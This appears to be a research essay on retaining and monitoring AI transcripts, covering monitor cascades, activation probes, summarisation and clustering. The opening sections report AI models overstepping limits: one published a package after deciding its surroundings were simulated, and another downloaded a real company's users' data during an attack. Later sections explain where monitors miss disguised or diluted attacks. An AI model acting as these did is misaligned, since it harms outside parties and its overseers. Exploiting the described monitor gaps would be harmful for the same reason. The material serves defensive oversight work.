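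Anthropic reached this view by experimenting on the stored transcripts. In one test, it showed each tool call's output from Mythos 5's run to a fresh copy of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%.

In another test, researchers added evidence that the internet was real, then restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. In 88% of the restarts, up from about 11%, the model wrote that its target might be real, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

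Neither experiment would have been possible if Anthropic had kept only a flag, a score or a short summary. A summary written at the time might well have repeated the model's claim that everything was simulated.

Anthropic had not previously tracked biased reasoning closely, so it went back to its training records and used AI classifiers to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. Mild forms appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes across five models, with no sign that training was making them more common. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. These cases clustered in computer tasks that had no working solution, so Anthropic could identify specific environments to fix or remove.

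The rates are approximate because staff could not check all the classifiers' decisions by hand. Anthropic has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single figure. Still, without the old episodes, Anthropic could have measured the behaviour only from that point on and could not have told whether it was new.

### When the flags were missing too

The contractor traffic of May 2025 to April 2026 is a different case, because Anthropic knew which harm to look for but had lost the means of detecting it. The biological classifiers were off, so there were no flags to review, and Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the conversations.

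The Next Web gives the counts from the later scan. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that a person had sent during the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | none reported |
| Deliberate testing of the safeguards (red-teaming) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
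| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

In a search of 133 million exchanges, staff read only 92 transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse in them, though a handful could have served either harmless or harmful purposes. The small number of transcripts read suggests that a developer can search a huge store of logs without exposing much of it to human readers.

The weakest part of the check is the red-teaming group. If 30 random transcripts out of 378 contain nothing concerning, the 95% upper limit for the whole group is still about 34 concerning transcripts. Anthropic also concedes that one of its vendors could probably have hired a malicious person before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Someone in that role would have had a ready excuse for asking about biological weapons. A team that reads 50 transcripts a week could have read the other 348 in about seven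 weeks, which seems a reasonable amount of time here.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and, in its view, meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. thezvi thinks a single exchange could be enough for someone stuck on one problem. Short conversations also don't rule out sustained help, since the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges over the eleven months. To check for sustained help, as for other aggregate signals, Anthropic would have to group the conversations by person, but the published counts are for single transcripts.

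The discovery also led Anthropic to think it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. A developer can use a scan to determine what happened in a gap it has found, but not how many gaps remain.

### What airlines found in their flight data

Airlines have faced a similar choice with flight recorders, which store many measurements throughout a flight. The standard method, exceedance detection, flags a flight when a measurement passes a limit that experts set in advance, such as a maximum speed at a given height during the approach. It doesn't flag hazards for which nobody has set a limit.

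In *Analysis of Flight Data Using Clustering Techniques for Detecting Abnormal Operations*, Li, Das, Hansman and colleagues (2015) looked for unusual flights with a method that needed no preset limits. They turned the measurements from each flight's takeoff or approach into a single list of numbers, compressed the lists and grouped flights with similar ones. They counted a flight as abnormal if it fitted none of the groups.

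They tested it on 365 flights by Boeing 777s and 25,519 by Airbus A320s, and compared it with exceedance detection and a second anomaly detection method. Both anomaly methods found operationally significant flights that exceedance detection could not. The grouping method worked better on continuous measurements, such as speed, while the other was more sensitive to discrete ones, such as switch positions. Some of the unusual flights were harmless, so experts still had to judge what each anomaly meant.

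That last step is much harder with AI transcripts. An airline's experts would have about 255 flights to examine if they took the most unusual 1% of the A320 flights, but 1% of 50 million transcripts is 500,000. Flights are also far more alike than transcripts. Every flight takes off and lands, so software can line up two approaches second by second, whereas two agents' runs may have almost nothing in common.

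Anomaly detection also misses common problems, because they don't look unusual. If thousands of agents learn the same bad habit, their runs form their own group, and the method classifies them as normal.

The comparison works best for sets of similar runs. Runs of the same capture-the-flag exercise start with the same instructions and machines, so a run that spends hours looking for an email provider and a phone number, as Mythos 5's did, could stand out even if nobody had thought to forbid that behaviour. A developer could rank the runs within each exercise by how unusual they are and read the first few. For the whole stream, giving a summariser open-ended instructions may be more practical.

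### What it costs to keep everything

Storage is probably the smallest expense. If 100 million transcripts a week averaged 100 kilobytes, a year's worth would fill about 520 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a typical order of magnitude for cloud storage, storing them would cost around $10,000 a month.

Searching is more expensive. If Claude could read an average transcript for one cent, reading all 481 million would cost $4.8 million, while reading only the 9.2 million left after the first stage would cost $92,000. The true cost per transcript could be much higher, since each run in the four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, but the first stage would still reduce the reading cost 52-fold.

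The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* suggests that few other developers could run a search on this scale. It adds that companies have to report incidents only once they know about them. A developer that deletes its logs early and never searches them will therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that looks carefully, even if its models behave worse. A rule that required developers to search their logs, or at least to keep them so others could, would weaken the incentive not to look.

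Stored transcripts also need protection because they can contain sensitive material even when no customer was involved. During its attack, Opus 4.7 downloaded the email addresses of a real company's users and read some of their chat histories. Any transcript that includes those tool results contains the same private data. Anthropic limited which transcripts it released to protect the affected organisations.

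Transcripts are also valuable to competitors. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic treats roughly 10,000 transcripts as enough for a distillation attack, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission. Anthropic defends against this partly by showing users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning. Someone who stole an internal store of the full reasoning would bypass that defence.

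Sharing transcripts with outside investigators puts copies in more places. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an investigation of the four incidents. METR disclosed that in May attackers had probed its public systems and had tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but regards the episode as a near miss.

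Anthropic plans to bring the logs of all its critical AI development together and have AI search them for problems, according to the risk report that thezvi quotes. A central store makes a search less likely to overlook a whole set of transcripts, as the July search did, but a single break-in could then expose far more.

### How long to keep customers' conversations

The main drawback of keeping logs of customers' traffic is the loss of privacy. Some customers have arrangements that stop Anthropic from retaining their data, but the company is now moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes two reasons for this. One is to catch aggregate signals of cyberattacks and of work on biological weapons. The other is to detect stolen accounts and access keys that attackers use against the customer's own systems, staff or clients.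 Anthropic has seen such attacks and caught several of them only by looking across many requests.

Under the second reason, customers also get some benefit from retention. But the commentary objects that Anthropic is overriding their preference in order to improve its own detection, and predicts that highly regulated organisations will start to leave. A hospital or law firm may have chosen an arrangement without retention because it has promised confidentiality to its patients or clients. Restricting access to the stored data doesn't fully answer that objection, because the data can still leak, and a court may order a company to hand it over.

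Keeping data for thirty days would let Anthropic link the steps of a short campaign, but many retrospective questions need older data. The internal cases show how old the evidence can be by the time anyone looks for it. The last two columns are hypothetical because the 30-day policy covers customers' data, not these records.

| Records | Age when Anthropic looked | Left after a 30-day limit | Left after a six-month limit |
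|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest runs found in the July review | about three months | none | all |
| The January run of Opus 4.6 | six to eight months | none | none |
| Contractor conversations | up to eleven months | about the last month | about the last six months |

The case for long retention is therefore strongest for a developer's own evaluations, training runs and internal agents, which involve few private conversations and produced all four of Anthropic's incidents. For customers' conversations, a developer could delete the text after 30 days and keep less revealing data for longer, such as monitor scores or the web addresses an agent contacted. But it would have to choose that data in advance, again guessing what someone might later want to ask.

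The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically. The companies that provide these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

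The Act would probably not have required Anthropic to keep the January transcript, because it generally exempts testing done before a system goes on the market. Where the logging rules do apply, they require a record of events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system's operation, which can be much less than a full transcript. A company could comply by logging only the kinds of events it expects to matter, and its log might then contain no evidence of a harm it didn't expect.

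## Scoring every event at an affordable cost

Anthropic could afford to search 481 million stored transcripts because a cheap first scan left only 1.9% of them for Claude to read. A *cascade* applies the same method to new activity as it arrives. A cheap monitor scores every transcript, and an expensive one reads only those that score above a first threshold.

### What a cascade costs

If the cheap monitor costs *c*₁ per transcript, the expensive one costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *p* of what it reads, then

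average cost per transcript = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

If the cheap monitor costs 1 per transcript, the expensive monitor costs 100, and the cheap monitor passes on 5% of transcripts, the average cost per transcript is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6, compared with 100 for running the expensive monitor on everything. For the same money, a developer could run the expensive monitor alone on a random 6% of transcripts, but it would miss at least 94% of the harmful ones on average.

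Because harmful transcripts are rare, the share passed on depends almost entirely on what harmless ones look like. *StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors for misbehaving agents, uses the same formula, with a first stage of fixed text-matching rules that cost almost nothing to run. The rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps in its test set, so a language model had to judge only the rest, and the cost fell by the same percentage. The saving would be smaller for a developer whose ordinary traffic was more often flagged as suspicious by the rules.

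The cheap stage also sets a ceiling on recall, since the expensive monitor never reads what the first stage drops. Suppose that harmful transcripts score on average two standard deviations higher than harmless ones on the cheap monitor, and that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread:

| Harmless transcripts passed on | Highest possible recall | Cost per transcript |
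|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2 |
| 5% | 64% | 6 |
| 20% | 88% | 21 |
| 40% | 96% | 41 |

Lowering the first threshold from the second row to the third raises the ceiling from 64% to 88% and makes the cascade 3.5 times as expensive. The extra cost is all computing, since reviewers who read the 50 transcripts that the expensive monitor scores highest still read 50. How much of the gain reaches them depends on the expensive monitor, which may score some of the additional harmless transcripts above harmful ones.

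### How activation probes work

As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers while the model runs. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results:

score = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*)

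Here the *a*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1.

Probes add little computation because the model has to calculate its activations anyway to write a reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters, small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many. With a probe, *c*₁ in the cost formula is therefore close to zero.

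The saving disappears for old transcripts. Activations take up far more space than text, so a developer is unlikely to store them. Without stored activations, it would have to run last year's logs through the model again to use a new probe on them. Outside testers who can reach a model only through its public interface can't use probes at all.

### How accurate probes are in tests

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, using activations from one layer of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contained text written by people. The average AUROC was above 0.91. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the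 best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language model caught 55%.

Neither would be good enough alone. But the probe's recall was substantially better at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are acceptable in a first stage. It also made different errors from the language models, so combining the two worked well. In one cascade, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters processed only the 40% of conversations where the probe's scores were least certain, and the cascade performed as well as running that model on every conversation.

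These test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, and precision depends on that mix. Catching 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1% gives a precision of 98% in a balanced set. With ten harmful transcripts in a million, as in the earlier example, the same rates give a precision of 0.04%. The cascade's selection rule also depends on the mix. McKenzie and colleagues sent the conversations with scores closest to the median to the next stage. The median falls between the two groups in a balanced set, but the median transcript in live traffic is an ordinary harmless one, so a developer should send the highest-scoring transcripts instead.

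Their rule also escalates a fixed share of each batch, regardless of how many cases need a second look. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) describes a cascade that decides case by case whether the expensive model is worth calling, while keeping the number of calls within a set limit.

Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect attempts to get help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compares several probe designs with language models that read the same prompts. The table shows the error rates for a simple probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, for the probe design the researchers selected, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

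| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, falsely flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, falsely flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Direct requests for attacks, missed | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Attacks built up over several turns, missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Attacks disguised in a story, missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

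The selected probe caught direct requests as well as Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the running cost, but it missed about twice as many of the gradual and disguised attacks. A cascade that sent Flash about 8% of the prompts had a lower overall error rate than Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. That is less than 8% of Flash's cost, perhaps because the prompts passed on were shorter than average. Cost depends on the number of tokens read, so *p* in the cost formula should be a share of tokens when transcripts vary greatly in length.

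Google's cascade uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low and sends only the events with scores in between to Flash. A developer with a short review queue would want the more expensive model to check the highest-scoring events too, because false alarms among them would otherwise go straight to a human reviewer.

### What live traffic adds

Measuring how much harm a monitor misses requires labeled data, such as a test set. Live traffic is unlabeled, so it shows only how many transcripts the monitor passes on or flags in practice.

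Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version of the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In this version, separate language models checked prompts and replies. They added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations.

An intermediate version was a cascade of two language models. The first cost a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Taking the first model's cost as 1, the total was 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little, so Anthropic replaced the first stage with a probe that costs almost nothing. The probe passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the total falls to 0.055 × 3 ≈ 0.17. The drop from 1.3 to 0.17 is close to the eightfold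 saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

In the final version, a linear probe scores every exchange as Claude writes its reply. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. A classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads whatever the probe flags, and the final score is a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025 Anthropic ran this system in the background on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%.

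Even if every flag was a false alarm, the system wrongly flagged no more than about one exchange in 2,000. That rate is probably acceptable for a blocking system, but it would be far too high for offline review, since 100 million exchanges would produce 50,000 flags. The live run gives no estimate of recall.

To look for attacks the system misses, Anthropic had people try to break it for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Five such attacks had succeeded against the intermediate version in 569,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded at a lower rate against the final version, but one success is too few to establish an improvement, because the 95% interval extends to about 5.6 successes in 198,000 attempts, which is higher than the intermediate version's rate.

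Google has used Kramár and colleagues' findings to deploy probes in Gemini, but their paper gives no results from that deployment. Some of the ordinary prompts in their tests came from real users, so the 0.7% false positive rate may be close to what Google sees in practice. The rates for missed attacks come from prompts that security experts selected or the researchers generated, and real attackers may write differently.

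### What a score for every event makes possible

A cascade gives every transcript a score, including the large majority that neither the expensive monitor nor a person will read. The developer can use these scores to guide later searches and audits, and to change the threshold afterwards. Suppose that 40 of last week's million transcripts scored at least 90, and 300 scored at least 80. A team that can read 50 a week would set the threshold at 90. If an incident brings in more reviewers, the developer already knows that lowering the threshold to 80 would give them 260 more transcripts from that week, and it can also apply the new threshold to earlier weeks.

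The developer can also watch the whole distribution of scores for shifts. If the scores of harmless events have a standard deviation of 1, chance moves the average of a million independent scores by only about 0.001 from week to week. A rise of 0.01 would be a clear sign that the monitor, the model or the users had changed.

Rare harm has almost no effect on the average score. If ten transcripts in a million are harmful and each scores two points higher than usual, the average rises by 0.00002. A thousand would raise it by 0.002, which is hard to tell from chance. The number of high scores is more sensitive. About 1,350 harmless transcripts in a million score above 3, and the thousand harmful ones would add about 160, more than four times the usual random variation. Detecting that increase still requires stable traffic, and real traffic changes with weekends and new products.

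### When scores drift

A probe learns to detect harmful text from one model's activations. If the developer updates that model, the same text may produce different activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, changed the models in twelve ways and tested the probes again. Quantisation, which stores weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

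The damage depended heavily on what the probe detected. Probes for personal information had a drop of that size in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Usually the model still represented the distinction, but in a slightly different way. Duan repaired all 111 damaged probes that needed it by comparing the old and new models' activations on the same texts, without new labels.

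A probe can also fail while its AUROC stays the same, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the order doesn't change but more harmless transcripts cross the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left them unchanged through 16 updates of public models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 across their 18 main comparisons.

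The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine comparisons in the first phase of the study, but in only two of nine in the second. The two phases used different kinds of update and presented the prompts differently, so the results don't show which kind of update is riskier.

In the worst case, a developer that handles 50 million transcripts a week would pass on about 7.5 million harmless ones instead of 500,000. The cascade in the earlier example would cost 16 per transcript instead of 2. Reviewers or accountants would soon notice either increase. Drift toward fewer flags is more dangerous, because a sudden drop looks like an improvement. In one of the second-phase comparisons, the flag rate on harmless prompts fell by at least half.

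Shire and Kim tested a check for both problems that takes little compute. The developer keeps a set of harmless prompts, scores them again after each update, and estimates the false positive rate from the mean and spread of the new scores. In first-phase tests across the models' layers, the check caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and raised a false alarm in 10% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2%. Choosing a new threshold from the same stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to its target in all nine first-phase comparisons.

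Thresholds can fail even if the model stays the same. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a threshold meant to flag at most 10% of harmless AI agent runs flagged 18.67% of them in the benchmark's test data. The probability of a gap that large by chance was about 0.2%, so the calibration and test runs must have differed in some way.

Another of its datasets had only 23 harmless examples, too few to set a threshold. To be 95% confident that no more than a share α of harmless runs will score above the highest score seen so far, a developer needs *n* independent harmless examples, where (1 − α)^*n* is at most 5%. That means 29 examples for a 10% limit and 59 for a 5% limit. A 0.004% limit, the false positive rate that would let reviewers in the first example read their entire queue, requires about 75,000. A large developer has that many harmless transcripts, but runs of the same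 task are not independent, so it may need many more.

Calibration on harmless transcripts controls only false alarms, so it doesn't protect recall when a new kind of harm appears. Google's selected probe missed 9% of direct requests for attacks but 42% of those disguised in a story, at the same threshold. McKenzie and colleagues warn that probes, too, can miss harms that developers didn't think of in advance.

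### Why long transcripts are harder to score

Tests by Anthropic showed that even a capable language model catches less harmful text as harmless text accumulates around it. A probe that averages scores across a prompt can miss a short attack simply because the attack barely changes the average. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, an attack of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the average score. The averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts.

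A probe that uses the highest score anywhere in the prompt avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt gives it more chances to raise a false alarm. One such design falsely flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 1% of short ones. The selected probe scores ten-token windows, weighting the tokens in each by how relevant they seem, and uses the highest window score. It missed 3% of the attacks in long prompts and falsely flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much.

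A monitor's performance on short transcripts may not predict its performance on long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven language-model monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results showed no sign of this drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly with length, but no individual monitor did. A developer therefore has to test its own monitor on transcripts of the lengths its agents produce.

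Monitoring also gets more expensive as transcripts grow. Pramod and colleagues point out that the cost rises with the square of the length if a monitor rereads the whole history after every message. For 100 messages of equal length, such a monitor reads the equivalent of 5,050 messages instead of 100. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) reduces this cost for agents that operate a computer through its screen. After each action, a summariser briefly describes what the agent did and what changed, and the monitor reads these descriptions instead of the earlier screenshots. For coding agents, *Back to Basics* uses one monitor to read the full transcript and pick out suspicious steps, and another to examine only those steps.

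The *ledger method* separates finding facts from judging them. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested it on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays back money she owes to friends. They lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens with harmless email and file searches, and inserted four kinds of violation:

- a payment to a slightly misspelled address;
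- a payment to the wrong person for a named role;
- a large forbidden transfer split into smaller ones;
- spending from a category the user had ruled out.

Yang and colleagues tested an ordinary monitor, which read the whole transcript and gave it a suspicion rating from 1 to 5, against a ledger method. In the ledger method, one model listed the relevant facts in neutral terms, and a second model rated the transcript from that list alone. They measured how much higher the average rating was for harmful transcripts than for nearly identical harmless ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the ordinary monitor, this difference shrank to about zero in the longest transcripts. With the ledger, it stayed above 1.5 for most kinds of violation.

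The neutral wording also prevented refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to assess 80% to 100% of the transcripts with split payments, apparently because it interpreted the question as a request to help launder money. But neutral wording sometimes hid the violation. For example, three transfers of $3,100 look ordinary in a list unless the second model recognises them as parts of one forbidden payment.

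The comparison probably overstates the ledger's contribution, because some of the improvement may come from the first model's more specific instructions. That model received separate instructions on which facts to extract for each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for anything concerning. On real traffic, someone would have to decide which facts belong in the ledger before knowing what had gone wrong. The transcripts also came from a single artificial task, and the weakest model gained little on the harder violations. The first model still has to read every token, so the ledger doesn't reduce the cost of reading.

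## Summarising and clustering the whole stream for human readers

The ledger method condenses transcripts for another model to judge, but models can also condense the whole stream for people. Anthropic has published two systems that do this: *hierarchical summarisation*, which turns each account's activity into a short report, and Clio, which groups similar conversations and gives each group a title. Both give a reviewer a partial view of activity that no classifier has flagged, if the summaries keep the important details.

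### From single interactions to a report on an account

Anthropic used hierarchical summarisation when it launched computer use, Claude's ability to operate a desktop, in October 2024. As Sumers and colleagues describe it, the system works in four steps:

1. A model reads one interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. It writes a structured summary of a few hundred tokens, covering what the user wanted, any real-world outcome, and details such as the languages used.
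2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a *usage summary*. This breaks the activity down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model also grades the activity for harm, following instructions that define several tiers and give examples of each.
4. Reviewers read the usage summaries with worrying grades and open the cited interactions to check them.

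If a 150,000-token interaction becomes a 300-token summary, 500 summaries take up as much space as the original. A model can therefore compare 500 interactions at once, and so can recognise a click farm.

The harm grade still works like a flag, because people read only the accounts it picks out. But it is not limited to a list of known harms, because the model is also instructed to flag overtly harmful use that no tier describes. The system flagged attempts to buy explosives components and precursors (the chemicals used to make explosives), which its specification did not cover.

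This case shows that open-ended instructions can catch an unlisted harm, though it was an easy case because most readers would find such a purchase alarming. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst that Anthropic found in real use was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

### How Anthropic checked the summaries

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which uses the system, compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries of single interactions with the originals, drawn from both real traffic and internal attempts to misuse the model. They checked whether the summaries were accurate, with no invented content, and complete, with everything important included. They rated both on a four-point scale of yes, mostly, partially or no. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough for deciding whether the activity was harmful.

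A high average can hide poor results on the interactions that matter most. Suppose 5% of the rated interactions were harmful, and the summaries were complete for all of the harmless interactions but only 60% of the harmful ones. Overall, 98% of the summaries would still be complete.

Anthropic published no such figures for usage summaries, which are harder to check because they contain broader inferences. Reviewers read the usage summary first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the cited prompts and a random sample of the account's other prompts. Anthropic found the usage summaries highly reliable and used the reviewers' judgments to measure the precision and recall of the harm grades. But recall measured this way can miss the summariser's omissions, because reviewers had no reason to open the original prompts if the summary left out the harmful part of an account's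 activity.

The second round of summarising can lose far more than the first. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted Anthropic's method to study how agents changed during training. A model first cut each run fivefold, from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. It then condensed 36 of these summaries into another 10,000 tokens, a 36-fold cut that left an average of about 280 tokens per run. That is enough to study trends across training, but a single odd command is unlikely to appear in the final summary.

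### An outside test with computer-using agents

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden user with full privileges. Nine models acted as the agent, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Claude 4, 3.7 and 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o served as monitors.

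When the monitors could read the task instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, they detected an average of 77% of the tasks. Every task was malicious, so this figure is recall, although the paper calls it accuracy. The test gives no false positive rate, and a monitor that labelled everything malicious would have scored 100%. The same monitors detected 83% to 100% of ordinary harmful requests, such as a request for fake news. These are easier to judge because they usually lead to a single reply.

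Hierarchical summarisation improved detection by up to 13%. Tian and colleagues tried it on one agent, Claude 4 Sonnet, with two of the monitors, and the stronger monitor gained more. Each of the 52 tasks was run once, so the largest gain is five to seven more tasks detected, some of which could be due to chance. The runs were also short, at most 15 steps. The result is encouraging for summaries of a single run, but it doesn't show how well a monitor finds a pattern in hundreds of interactions from one account.

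### How Clio groups conversations

Much of the later work on clustering AI transcripts builds on Clio, which Anthropic published in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, adapted a technique that others had already applied to general text:

1. For each conversation, a model extracts several *facets*, such as the topic or the language. Software computes simple ones, such as the number of turns.
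2. Another model converts one facet, for example the topic, into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, moves every centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
4. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a description.
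5. The system arranges thousands of clusters under a few dozen broad headings, and analysts explore them on a map.

An analyst can colour the map by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused. Nobody has to specify a harm in advance, and which clusters appear does not depend on a score.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio gets the main topics right, but it could still miss misuse that is a small detail in a conversation about something else. Clio is also cheap to run. One run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so 50 million would cost about $24,000 at the same rate. Agents' transcripts would probably cost more because they are much longer than most chats.

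Four measures protect users' privacy. The model leaves private details out of the conversation summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio then discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any remaining cluster that contains private information. In a check on 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final clusters.

For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and final privacy check that it applies when studying general usage, because a minimum size would also hide small groups of attackers. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, and only a few authorised staff may see them.

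### What Clio found

Clio revealed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and found they were working together to produce spam. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complicated prompt. In a third investigation, staff found people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic removed the accounts in all three cases. Several of these groups varied their wording enough to get past a search for matching text, but their conversations were similar enough in meaning for Clio to group them.

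Anthropic also used Clio to look for unforeseen problems, both after the launch of computer use and before the 2024 US elections. In the election work, a model picked out conversations about US politics and voting, and staff then examined clusters of them. Most of the election activity they removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the rules already prohibited. The published account shows that Clio can lead people to violations they weren't specifically searching for, but it describes no entirely new kind of election harm.

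The comparison with Anthropic's classifiers bears most directly on flagged-only review. Claude gave each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5, and Tamkin and colleagues compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The clusters where they disagreed showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

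A developer can use this method to find whole categories that its classifiers miss, without having people read a random sample of unflagged conversations. It doesn't measure recall, because the comparison treats one model's concern scores as the truth. If that model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of unsafe conversation, the comparison won't reveal a problem in that cluster.

### Searching and clustering agents' transcripts

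Anthropic still describes hierarchical summarisation as a complement to Clio, because it examines individual users in depth while Clio gives a broad view across many. Other developers and researchers have adapted both to agents. *TraceDance* (2026) used Clio's method on 20,000 sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw. A model wrote one short phrase for each session's subject area and another for its type of task, and k-means sorted each set of phrases into 20 clusters. When a session grew so long that the agent shortened its own history, the model received only the part before the first shortening. That is adequate for classifying tasks, which was the purpose, but a monitor that did the same would miss anything the agent did later.

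Some tools start from a question instead. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* describes Docent, which summarises, clusters and searches agents' transcripts. In Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model reads each transcript to answer one question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and a later step groups the answers by cause. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes a similar tool that lets users check its AI scanners against human-labelled examples. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used AI reviewers to look for agents cheating in its evaluations because it had too many transcripts to read by hand.

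These tools make retrospective scans easier, but someone usually has to think of the question. Searching for something an agent failed to do is especially awkward. *Insights Generator* (2026) tells its search agents to search for the text that the missing step would have produced, then compare the runs that contain it with those that don't. For example, a developer looking for agents that deleted files without making a backup would search for signs of a backup, then examine the deletions without one.

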